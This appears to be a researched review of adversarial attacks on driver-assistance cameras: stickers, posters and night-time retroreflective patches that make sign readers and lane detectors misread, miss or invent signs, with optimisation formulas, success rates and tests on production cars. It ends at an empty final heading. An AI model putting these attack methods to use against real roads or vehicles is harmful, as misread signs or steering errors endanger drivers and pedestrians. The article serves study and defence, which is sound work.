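# Attacks on traffic sign, lane and road-marking perception in driver assistance

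## How driver-assistance cameras read signs and lane lines

Driver-assistance systems steer a car and control its speed while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. Many of them use software to analyse images from a camera behind the windscreen. Traffic sign recognition finds and identifies road signs, then shows them to the driver or passes them to speed control. Lane centring detects the lines on either side of the car and steers midway between them. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled example images instead of following rules written by an engineer, now do much of this work. Since 2017, researchers have shown that printed posters and stickers can cause these networks to make errors. A physical change chosen to make a vision model err while people still read the scene correctly is called an adversarial alteration. How much an alteration matters depends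 on what the car does with the camera's images.

### From sign to dashboard

A driver-assistance camera records a stream of still images, or frames. As the car approaches a 50 km/h sign, the sign covers only a few pixels in the early frames. A detector searches each frame for regions that look like signs and draws a box around each candidate. A classifier then decides which sign the box contains. Some earlier research systems used separate programs for the two steps. *Rogue Signs* (2018), a study of attacks on sign readers, found round signs with a geometric search for circles, then passed each cropped region to a neural network that decided whether it was a sign and labelled it. In newer systems, a single neural object detector usually does both steps. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes one-stage detectors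 such as YOLO, which are fast, from two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which propose regions before classifying them and are known for accuracy.

Glare or a passing lorry can spoil a single frame, so the software tracks the box around a detected object from frame to frame and combines the readings. According to Wang and colleagues, tracking alone typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after the software stops detecting it. Many production cars add a sign memory, which keeps a detected sign until the car has passed the sign's position.

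Many cars also use map data. Toyota's owner's manual page *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* describes a function that gets signs from the front camera, the navigation system or both. It may stop displaying a sign after the car turns onto another road or travels a certain distance without a new sign. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating body, found that the Mercedes C-Class combines map limits with live camera readings to handle fixed, variable and temporary signs. Map data can correct the camera's errors but can also introduce new ones. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, from the Model Y manual, warns that the car can misjudge which road it is on and display the limit of the road next to it.

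Sign recognition is no longer limited to luxury cars. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence that 13 offered the feature.

### From lane line to steering command

Lane centring has to produce a steering angle many times a second, so it involves more steps. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical design. The software crops the frame to the patch of road ahead. A neural network marks points along each lane line, and a fitting routine draws a smooth curve through the points. The software then computes a desired path, normally halfway between the left and right curves. A controller works out the steering angle that will keep the car closest to that path, given its speed and current steering. The steering motor carries out the command within a limit on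 how fast the angle may change.

Most of the published detail comes from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that researchers can inspect. Its network predicted lane points, fitted polynomials to them and gave each line a probability as a measure of confidence, according to *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021). *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined a version that processed 20 frames a second and carried some information over from each frame to the next. That version also made its own estimate of where the car should go and averaged it with the midline between the two lane lines.

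An error in detecting one lane line can affect steering. Suppose the real lines lie 1.8 metres to the left and right of the car's centre, and the network places the right-hand line 0.6 metres too far out. The midline then moves 0.3 metres to the right. If the network's own path estimate is still correct, the average of the midline and that estimate moves 0.15 metres to the right, and the controller starts to steer towards it. This slightly changes the camera's position, so the early error alters every later image.

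*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) called this modular design the industry standard at the time. End-to-end models plan a path directly from the images, so they have no separate lane-detection step to attack.

### Systems that inform and systems that act

The effect of a misread sign or lane line depends on whether the car only displays the reading or acts on it. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes systems that only inform, alert or warn, because they do none of the driving. A dashboard speed-limit display is one such system. Lane centring alone is Level 1, as Bosch's *How the lane centering assist works* explains, and becomes Level 2 when combined with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance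 to the car in front.

According to the SAE chart reproduced in PAVE's handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the person in the driver's seat at Level 2 is still driving, even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. They must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. From Level 3 upwards, the chart says that the person is not driving while the feature is on. The *Safety* page of openpilot's documentation describes an alert driver as necessary but not sufficient for safe use.

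Current manuals and product pages show that driver-assistance systems differ widely between makers. Toyota (2026) says that cars with its Safety Sense 4.0 package recognise and display speed limit, stop and do-not-enter signs, so a misread speed limit misinforms the driver. The package's lane centring actively steers, provided the car detects lane markers and the driver has switched cruise control on, so a misread lane line can turn the wheel.

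Hyundai's *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist operation* describes a single function that displays the speed limit and warns the driver, with a blinking display and a sound, when the car exceeds it. When the limit changes, an arrow appears so that the driver can adjust the cruising speed with a switch. In cars with navigation, the function can adjust the cruising speed automatically on roads with limits of 70 km/h or more, once the driver has matched it to the limit. Kia's *Auto set speed change*, for the 2026 Tasman, describes almost the same behaviour.

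Ford's system needs less driver input. According to Ford's *What is Speed Sign Recognition?*, when cruise control is on and the camera detects a limit below the set speed, the car slows to that limit automatically. The driver can add a tolerance or switch the function off. Mercedes-Benz's *Driver Assistance Features* describes one function that displays speed limits and warns the driver, another that adjusts the cruising speed to posted limits, and a third that uses lane lines to keep the car centred. With an optional package, the new electric CLA also brakes for stop signs and traffic lights while cruise control is on.

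A driver using cruise control in a Tesla Model Y can tap the displayed speed limit to adopt it as the cruising speed. Tesla's Model S manual describes Autosteer as lane centring that follows lane markings and road edges, and the driver can set it to start at the detected limit. On residential roads and others without controlled access, Autosteer allows at most 5 mph above the limit, so a limit read too high would also raise the maximum speed.

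### Why a network errs where people do not

A sign classifier learns from labelled example images, without being given a rule that a speed limit sign has a border and digits. Training adjusts the classifier's internal values until its outputs match the labels, and it can use any pattern that predicts the label, including textures too faint for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) called these patterns non-robust features because they are highly predictive on ordinary images but unreliable after small changes. In one experiment, they altered pictures until a network assigned them to another class, relabelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still learned to classify ordinary, unaltered pictures, so the non-robust features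 must have carried real information.

That explanation does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which fool a network without using those features directly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric cause. They examined the set of all images that a network assigns to one class, such as cat, with more than 90 per cent confidence. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. By their measure, real photographs of cats vary along roughly 10 of these dimensions, while the network's cat set extended along about 3,060. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to any other picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture of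 a dog or a lorry into it. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attack better, although even the most robust network's sets had far more dimensions than real photographs do.

These experiments used general image classifiers and faint digital changes, and a correlation across 18 networks is suggestive rather than conclusive. A sticker on a road sign differs from those changes in that people see it but disregard it, as they do dirt. The attacker's search has the same form in both cases: find a change δ to an image x that makes the network's most probable class for x + δ wrong, while keeping δ within some limit. In the laboratory, the limit is often 8 steps on a 255-step scale for every colour value, while on the road it is the sticker's outline and the colours a printer can produce.

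An attacker with access to the network's internals can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score of the wrong answer. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process, typically thousands of times. A printed pattern must also work at different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker usually averages each calculation over many simulated views of the same object.

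### Kinds of attack

Attacks on signs differ in the error they produce. A misreading attack makes the system mistake one sign for another. For example, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign can make the classifier report a speed limit. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a sign, so the dashboard can stay blank as a car approaches a stop sign with a printed patch on it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), considers object detectors harder to fool than classifiers, because the attacker has to defeat several overlapping boxes of different sizes at once. An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign where people see none. For example, a poster that looks like abstract art can make a stop sign appear on the display.

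Attackers can also alter the road surface in two ways. A false-lane attack adds marks that the system mistakes for a lane line. Sato and colleagues recount how researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent put white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines, and Tesla's Autopilot followed them. A road-patch attack leaves the real lines intact and adds a patterned surface that makes the system detect a bend in the lane. Sato's group designed a patch that looked like a dirty repair to the tarmac.

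Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, as anyone can with openpilot, whose code is public. A black-box attacker does not, for example someone who rents an ordinary car and can only watch its dashboard. Black-box attackers usually rely on transfer, which means building the pattern on a different model, the surrogate, and expecting it to work on the target too. Transfer often works between research models, and NIST cites evidence that separately trained networks tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an early case outside the laboratory, in which printed speed signs consistently misled a car's built-in sign reader on a test track. The signs also fooled other black-box classifiers.

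Per-frame success and vehicle-level success are easy to confuse. Per-frame success is the share of single images in which the attack fools the model. Vehicle-level success means that the car shows or does the wrong thing when the sign or lane matters. Suppose a camera films a stop sign in 60 frames and a patch hides it in 54 of them. Per-frame success is 90 per cent, but if one of the remaining six frames is enough for the car to register the sign and keep it, the attack fails at the vehicle level. Conversely, a poster that is detected as a stop sign in only six of 60 frames may still put a stop sign on the dashboard.

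### The argument in five links

The case that adversarial alterations endanger people on the road depends on five claims, each of which presupposes the ones before it.

1. An alteration fools the model. The pattern has to work in print, from the distances and angles of a real approach, and not only on a computer.
2. The effect reaches a real car. A production car runs a model that the attacker may never have seen, combines many frames and may consult a map.
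3. The car acts on it. A wrong number that a Toyota only displays is a smaller matter than a wrong cruising speed in a Ford.
4. Nobody corrects it in time. The driver at Level 2 has the duty to step in, and automatic emergency braking may step in as well, but a steering error can leave very little time for either.
5. Someone would bother to do it. An attacker needs a reason to prefer a computed pattern to cruder sabotage, such as stealing the sign.

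Because the probabilities multiply, if each claim held half the time, given the ones before it, all five would hold in about 3 cases out of 100. A success rate near 100 per cent on a research model is therefore weak evidence of danger in traffic. A natural misreading is an error on a sign, light or marking that nobody has tampered with to fool a machine. It can cause harm without an attacker or a special pattern, if the car acts on the error and the driver does not correct it in time.

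## Stickers that make one sign read as another

Nearly a decade of experiments supports the claim that altering a sign can fool a model that reads it. Many of them build on *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. This was a white-box misreading attack, because the researchers had built the classifier themselves. The paper appeared at a leading computer-vision conference in 2018, and researchers still reuse its method and test models.

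### How the 2018 method computes a sticker

Researchers could already fool classifiers by editing image files, but such edits rarely suit a real sign. They are often too faint for a camera to pick up, they spread into the background, which an attacker cannot control, and they may use colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Eykholt's group called its answer Robust Physical Perturbations. It searches for the pattern δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

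λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image. Multiplying δ by M erases the pattern wherever the mask is zero, so only the sticker areas change. To choose those areas, the researchers ran the search once over the whole sign with a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes. They then drew sticker shapes where those changes appeared and ran the search again.

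The expression ‖M·δ‖ measures the size of the change, and λ sets how much that size counts. A high λ gives a fainter pattern that people are less likely to notice. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances between that colour and all the colours the printer can produce. If one of those colours matches exactly, the product is zero and there is no penalty.

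The last term makes the pattern work as a real car approaches the sign. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, either a photograph from one of various distances, angles and lighting conditions or a copy with simulated changes of crop, brightness and shape. Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in that picture. J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from the attacker's target y*, here "Speed Limit 45". Because the search minimises the average of J, a pattern that works perfectly at two metres but fails at ten scores worse than one that works fairly well at both.

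### Results on two small classifiers

The group tested the method on two networks. LISA-CNN, a four-layer network trained on 17 common types of American sign from the LISA dataset, classified 91 per cent of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, reached 95.7 per cent.

In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted a success only if the classifier gave the target label and had classified an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. Stickers in an abstract pattern made LISA-CNN classify the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions, as did a full-size poster of a stop sign with subtle changes across its face. Stickers shaped like the graffiti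 words "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded from 10 positions. An abstract pattern computed for GTSRB-CNN made that network classify the sign as "Speed Limit 80" from 12 positions.

For the drive-by tests, the researchers fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame. Against LISA-CNN, the poster succeeded in all of these frames and the abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8 per cent. The stickers for GTSRB-CNN succeeded in 87.5 per cent. The researchers expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and at these per-frame rates the wrong answer would win.

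### What a cropped sign leaves out

In these experiments, the researchers cropped every image by hand, a task the car would have to do itself, so that the sign sat in the frame as it had when they computed the pattern. When they later cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the target answer in 70 per cent of images on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. They produced a wrong answer, whether or not it was the target, in 90 and 100 per cent respectively.

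Because the images were cropped, the network also didn't have to find a small sign in a street scene or decide whether there was a sign at all, as a detector must. LISA-CNN could only choose among its 17 signs. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested road signs of this kind on standard detectors and found that the detectors were not fooled. Eykholt's group soon reported that an improved version of its method could fool a detector as well. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, noted that self-driving cars more commonly use detectors than classifiers.

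Confidence matters too, because a sign reader can discard answers that fall below a threshold. With the abstract stickers, LISA-CNN's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" never exceeded 79 per cent, and from one position it was 37 per cent, against 31 per cent for "Stop". A car with an 80 per cent threshold would have discarded all 15 wrong readings and reported no sign, an error with different consequences. GTSRB-CNN was more confident, and 10 of its 12 "Speed Limit 80" readings would have passed the same threshold.

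The stationary tests also cover only the last 12 metres of an approach, which a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a second.

### Altered signs and logos in a drive-by test

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-cropping with a circle search like the one in *Rogue Signs* and discarded low-confidence predictions. Both of its classifiers were trained on GTSRB and correctly identified more than 98 per cent of the dataset's ordinary test images.

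The group started from real traffic signs, company logos, and blank discs decorated with shapes or words. The altered logos were appearing attacks on a classifier, because people see no traffic sign in a logo. The search resembled the 2018 method, except that it stopped rewarding fainter patterns once the change fell below a minimum size, because very faint changes disappear in printing and filming.

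For the road test, the researchers picked two patterns of each kind that had worked well in simulation, printed them as posters 30 inches (76 centimetres) across and mounted them on a pole. They drove towards the pole at about 16 km/h from 25 metres away, with a camera behind the windscreen. The classifier gave the target answer in 92.8 per cent of frames for altered traffic signs, 96.5 per cent for decorated discs and 52.5 per cent for logos. These percentages exclude frames in which the circle search found nothing. The altered traffic signs were also an easy case, since both the original and the target were speed limits.

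Sitawarin's group then ran the same footage through its second classifier as a black-box test. The best altered traffic sign succeeded in 96.7 per cent of frames and the best logo in 32.7 per cent. Transfer was far weaker across the whole digital collection, where 7.1 per cent of altered traffic signs and 14.3 per cent of logos fooled the second classifier. The high road-test figures therefore apply only to selected patterns. Both classifiers were also trained on the same images, which an attacker cannot assume of a carmaker's model.

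### Newer stickers and the models they fool

Much of the later work attacks the same two networks, so it may overstate the danger. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, compared eight network designs in digital white-box tests. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool, while two general-purpose designs, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted the attacks.

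They also pinned printed stop signs to a wall and moved a camera towards them. Their inconspicuous pattern fooled the LISA-CNN design in every frame when it was trained on American signs, but in only 1.7 per cent of frames when it was trained on German ones. The GTSRB-CNN design, trained on German signs, gave the target answer in 2.7 per cent of frames. Pavlitska's group only simulated changes of view, whereas Eykholt's group had also used photographs in the 2018 experiment. Still, the results suggest that the 2018 success rates depend heavily on the network, the training images and the details of the method.

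Researchers have recently tried to make stickers less conspicuous or easier to produce. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed only a thin ring around the sign's edge, so that digits and arrows stay visible. They attacked four classifiers, with full knowledge of each, using TSRD, a dataset with 58 sign categories. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. In digital tests, the best success rates were between 80 and 92 per cent, depending on the classifier.

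For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and cropped the photographs before classifying them. The patterns fooled the network they were made for in 78.3 per cent of cases and three others in 43 to 52 per cent. The success rate fell with distance. A sheet of A4 is 21 centimetres wide and an American stop sign about 76, so a print at 1.5 metres looks as large as a real stop sign at a little over 5 metres. The test therefore covers less than the last half-second of an approach at 50 km/h.

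Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for plain black or white rectangles that would cause an error at the same position on any sign. Their black-box attacker could see LISA-CNN's answers and confidence scores, and so could try every position and size. They digitally pasted the rectangles onto three Street View images, one each of a stop, yield and merge sign. The network misread all three signs with nearly every combination of one or two stickers. They did not test physical stickers, and three images are little evidence for a claim about all signs.

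The 2018 method still works on some newer networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two printed bars covering about 19 per cent of a real 35 mph sign. The researchers computed the pattern on other models, so the attack had to transfer to the classifiers being tested. They photographed the sign from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres and gave each photograph to four classifiers. Without a defence, the classifiers were right in 6 of the 16 cases. Attacks that use light instead of stickers have worked from farther away. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues misled classifiers from up to 20 metres with near-infrared light, which people cannot see.

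### Which altered signs count as adversarial

An adversarial alteration is defined by the attacker's intent and by whether people can still read the sign. The table applies both tests to five cases.

| Sign | Do people still read it? | Did someone choose the change to fool a model? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a full coat of paint | No | Makes no difference | Defaced |
| Legible stop sign with ordinary graffiti | Yes | No | Defaced; an error on it is a natural misreading |
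| Sign with a leaf that the wind stuck there | Yes | No | Naturally obscured; an error on it is a natural misreading |
| Sign with a leaf that someone positioned by testing it on a model | Yes | Yes | Adversarial |
| Sign with an optimised sticker | Yes | Yes | Adversarial |

Eykholt's group shaped its stickers like graffiti because people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it. A maintenance worker could not tell from the sign alone whether a vandal or an attacker had marked it. The car's error would be the same in both cases, but the two signs belong in different categories because only the attacker's is evidence that somebody attacks cars.

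In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) overlaid pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves on five sign images and gave them to the LISA-CNN network, which misread 10 of the 15 combinations. All three leaves turned a merge sign into a pedestrian crossing, only the maple leaf worked on the stop sign, and none worked on the yield sign. The researchers chose leaves because an attacker could blame a nearby tree. But each result is the best from a search over a grid of positions, eight rotations and sizes up to half the sign's area, so the 10 in 15 figure doesn't estimate how often a falling leaf would cause an error. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) applies the same idea to snow, also using Street View images.

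A sticker also stops being adversarial and becomes ordinary defacement if it hides so much of the sign that drivers cannot read it either. In Etim and Szefer's 2025 tests, the single black rectangle that produced the most confident errors measured 40 by 50 per cent of the sign. Etim and Szefer attribute the effect of larger black stickers to the area hidden. These studies mostly assume that people would still read the sign. Ji's group, for example, used image-similarity formulas to judge how well its patches blended in, without asking drivers.

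A sign made by lenticular printing also fails the definition, because the model sees the same sign that a person at the camera's position would see. Tiny ridged lenses over the print show one picture from one angle and a different picture from another. Sitawarin's group made a sign that showed "Speed limit 60" from one height and "No passing" from another, and its classifier identified both correctly. The trick would also be hard to use against a car, because by the group's formula the two lines of sight have to differ by at least 12.5 degrees. If a windscreen camera sits half a metre to the side of the driver's eyes, the angle becomes that wide only when the car is a little over two metres from the sign.

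### Defences tested against these attacks

Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. In *DARTS*, it cut the attacks' success rate in digital tests from 54.3 to 2.5 per cent for altered traffic signs and from 85.7 to 11.4 per cent for logos. The network still read 96.4 per cent of ordinary signs correctly.

Conventional adversarial training did much less against stickers than against the altered signs in *DARTS*. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) simulated the 2018 sticker attack on 40 stop-sign images, giving the attacker full knowledge of the defended network. After this training, the network read fewer than half of the images correctly under the stronger attacks. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer,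 reached about 60 per cent accuracy. The training probably worked better in *DARTS* because it uses slight changes spread over the whole image, much like the altered signs there, whereas a sticker makes a strong change in a small area.

Wu's group therefore trained the network on images with small computed rectangles in the most damaging positions. Accuracy against the simulated stickers rose above 90 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary signs of all kinds fell from about 99 to 95 per cent. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (Zhao and Stamm, 2021) also presents defences designed specifically for stickers, including one for a defender who knows nothing about the attack in advance.

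In the 2026 test with the 35 mph sign, the researchers trained the four classifiers with help from a vision-language model, a network that links images with text. Correct readings rose from 6 to 12 out of 16. The researchers did not test an attacker who computes a new pattern against the defended classifiers, and such attacks have broken many earlier defences.

A certified defence avoids this weakness by proving that no patch of a given size can change the answer. PatchCleanser, for example, blanks out part of the image and classifies the rest, moving the blank area through enough positions to cover any such patch completely at least once. It then repeats the process with two blank areas at a time. If the classification is correct for every pair, the image is certified.

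Masking part of the image to remove a patch works poorly on traffic signs, because a mask large enough to cover the patch can also cover the digits of a speed limit. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser with ordinary classifiers could certify only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of GTSRB test images. Training designed for masked signs raised the share to between 53.5 and 60 per cent. It also raised accuracy against patches that the researchers computed from about 74 per cent to between 81 and 86 per cent. At least 40 per cent of the images still had no guarantee, even though the classifier received each sign already cropped.

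## Hiding a real sign and inventing a false one

Most of the sticker experiments gave classifiers a cropped sign, but a car needs a detector to find the sign first. In 2017, researchers disagreed over whether any printed pattern could fool a detector on the road. Several groups soon built patterns that did. Some hid a real sign from the detector (hiding attacks), and others made it report a sign that wasn't there (appearing attacks). Both kinds of attack have since changed which signs production cars show on their displays.

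### Why a detector is a different target

YOLO v2, a detector from 2016, illustrates the difference between hiding a sign and inventing one. It divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*). For each box, it estimates the probability that the box contains an object and the probability that the object belongs to each of 80 classes, including "stop sign". It multiplies the first probability by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product is below a threshold. It then removes boxes that largely overlap.

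To fool a classifier, an attacker has to change only one answer per picture. To hide a stop sign from the detector YOLO v2, the attacker has to push the stop-sign score below the threshold in every box. The sign also grows and moves across the grid as the car approaches, so the pattern has to work in many different cells. An appearing attack, which makes the detector report a sign that isn't there, is easier in one respect because it needs only one box above the threshold.

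### The dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in distance would defeat physical attacks. They took 180 photographs of stop signs and altered 100 of them so that YOLO would miss the sign. They then printed the altered and unaltered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs and 29 per cent of those altered with the method that worked best at that distance. At 1.5 metres, it found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones, so the alterations had almost no effect.

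The test was weak because YOLO missed 72 per cent of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for the pattern to prevent. The researchers had also computed each pattern from a single picture, without simulating other distances. The stickers that Eykholt's group had designed for classifiers allowed for changes in distance and angle, so they tested the argument better.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of those stickers (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, October 2017). Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as reliably as real ones.

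Lu and colleagues blamed the cropping, because resizing the cut-out sign to a standard 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance before the image reaches the classifier. A detector's own boxes rarely fit the sign so exactly, so the pattern's position inside them varies. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings. In the July experiment, YOLO found 30 per cent of the unaltered signs in full photographs but only 11 per cent after cropping. The group claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

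In December, members of the same group produced such an object. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and searched for patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score across frames from many of these videos. When they digitally pasted three patterns into the footage, the detector found only 12 of 260 signs. The printed patterns were much less effective. As the researchers drove past, the detector found two of the printed signs about as often as an unaltered sign nearby. It found the third, which had by far the strongest pattern, 37 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the unaltered sign. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

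### Searching for a pattern that hides or creates a sign

Eykholt and colleagues adapted their sticker method to YOLO v2 by changing the sum that the search makes as small as possible:

λ·TV(M·δ) + NPS + average over i of J( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) )

As before, M confines the pattern δ to the sticker area, NPS penalises unprintable colours, and Tᵢ fits the pattern to each picture xᵢ. TV, the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. It replaces the earlier penalty on the size of the change and favours smooth areas of colour over fine speckle, which blurs away at a distance. The researchers also placed and rotated the sign at random during the search, because their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the image.

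For a hiding attack, J is the highest stop-sign probability in any of the 1,805 boxes. Suppose three boxes have stop-sign probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. The search lowers the first until it falls below 0.5, then lowers whichever of the first two is higher, until every probability is below the detection threshold. An average would work less well because it could fall while one box still detected the sign.

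For an appearing attack, the search first raises the confidence that a box contains some object to 0.2, and then raises the probability that the object is a stop sign. The group set YOLO v2's detection threshold at 0.1, so a box with a confidence above 0.2 and a stop-sign probability above 50 per cent would pass.

The researchers tested the hiding attack with a full-size poster over the sign and with two rectangular stickers on it. They started filming 30 feet (9 metres) away, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about two-thirds of a second. They also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the patterns. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

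| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Even in the white-box test, YOLO v2 detected the sign under the outdoor poster in 59 of 215 frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to miss the sign because it would go by the majority of frames, but a car that remembers signs it has detected could register it from far fewer frames.

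A preliminary "appearing" attack used several copies of a sticker, placed on a cupboard and an office wall, to make YOLO v2 report stop signs that weren't there. It did so in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video, at distances of up to 3 metres.

In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with altered posters of stop signs. They called their patterns overt and expected people to notice them but still recognise a stop sign. On this evidence, both sides of the 2017 dispute were partly right. Detectors were not fooled by patterns designed for cropped signs, but patterns designed for detectors could fool them if they were large and strong enough.

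### Patches that work in headlights

People may remove a conspicuous pattern from a sign, so Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, looked for a patch that would go unnoticed by day and fool a camera at night. They used retroreflective sheeting, which sends light back towards its source and makes ordinary road signs bright in headlights. A patch in the same colour as the sign beneath it blends in until headlights hit it.

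The researchers measured how several materials reflect light, reproduced them in a 3D simulation and searched for the patch with the lowest average value of

p(night) − α·p(day)

Here p is the model's confidence in the correct sign, and α, which they set to 1, weights the daytime confidence. A patch that leaves the confidence at 0.9 by day and cuts it to 0.1 at night scores −0.8. A patch that cuts it to 0.1 at both times scores 0, which is worse. The search needs access only to the model's output.

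In simulation, the best patches of one size made four of six models miss or misread a stop sign every time. On the other two models, the same approach succeeded in only 5 per cent of attempts against a Faster R-CNN trained on Mapillary, a street-scene dataset, and never against a YOLOv5 trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The training data matters, and an attacker would not know what a carmaker had used.

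The researchers then filmed real signs from a car moving at 5 to 25 km/h and analysed the videos with two models that the patches had fooled in simulation. Beyond 35 metres, the stop-sign patches succeeded in 87 to 100 per cent of frames. Between 15 and 20 metres, they succeeded in only 28 to 78 per cent, so the models often recognised the sign late, when the car was already close. From 15 metres, a car at 25 km/h can stop gently, but one at 50 km/h would need emergency braking. Patches on a 65 mph sign worked in at least 96 per cent of frames at every distance.

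Tsuruoka and colleagues also tested two 2024 production cars, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan e-Note, by driving each 20 times towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign. The Toyota recognised the unaltered sign in 95 per cent of runs and the patched sign in 40 per cent. For the Nissan, recognition fell from 90 to 25 per cent. When the patch worked, the Toyota could keep displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h, and the Nissan could show 60.

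The researchers report success rates of 60 and 75 per cent, but these include times when the cars would have missed an unaltered sign too. The drop in recognition, 55 and 65 percentage points, is a fairer measure. These results are good evidence that a hiding attack can work on a real car, although the cars moved at only 5 km/h and the researchers observed only the display.

The patches depend on darkness. In the outdoor tests, patches on stop signs became effective about 20 minutes before sunset, while patches on speed limit signs also worked in brighter evening light. Fifty people rated pictures of signs on a five-point scale, where higher scores meant less natural. The new patches scored 2.04 on average, close to the 1.81 for unaltered signs, while earlier kinds of patch scored at least 3.69.

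As a defence, the researchers put one polarising filter over the headlight and another, turned at right angles to it, over the camera. Retroreflected light keeps its polarisation, so the second filter blocks it. The filters defeated all the stop-sign attacks in their test, but one model misread the 65 mph sign in 25 per cent of cases. The models still recognised every unaltered sign. However, a polarising filter absorbs about half of a headlight's output, and real road signs are also retroreflective, so the filters could dim them as well.

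Other groups have tried different ways to disguise a patch. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an ink that is invisible until someone shines ultraviolet light on it. In *Artistic Adversarial Examples*, Zhuge, Tsuruoka and colleagues used an image generator trained on graffiti to design patches, which disrupted sign recognition with a success rate of up to 72.8 per cent. Projecting a false sign onto a surface is a separate technique that leaves nothing attached.

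### From noisy posters to ordinary pictures

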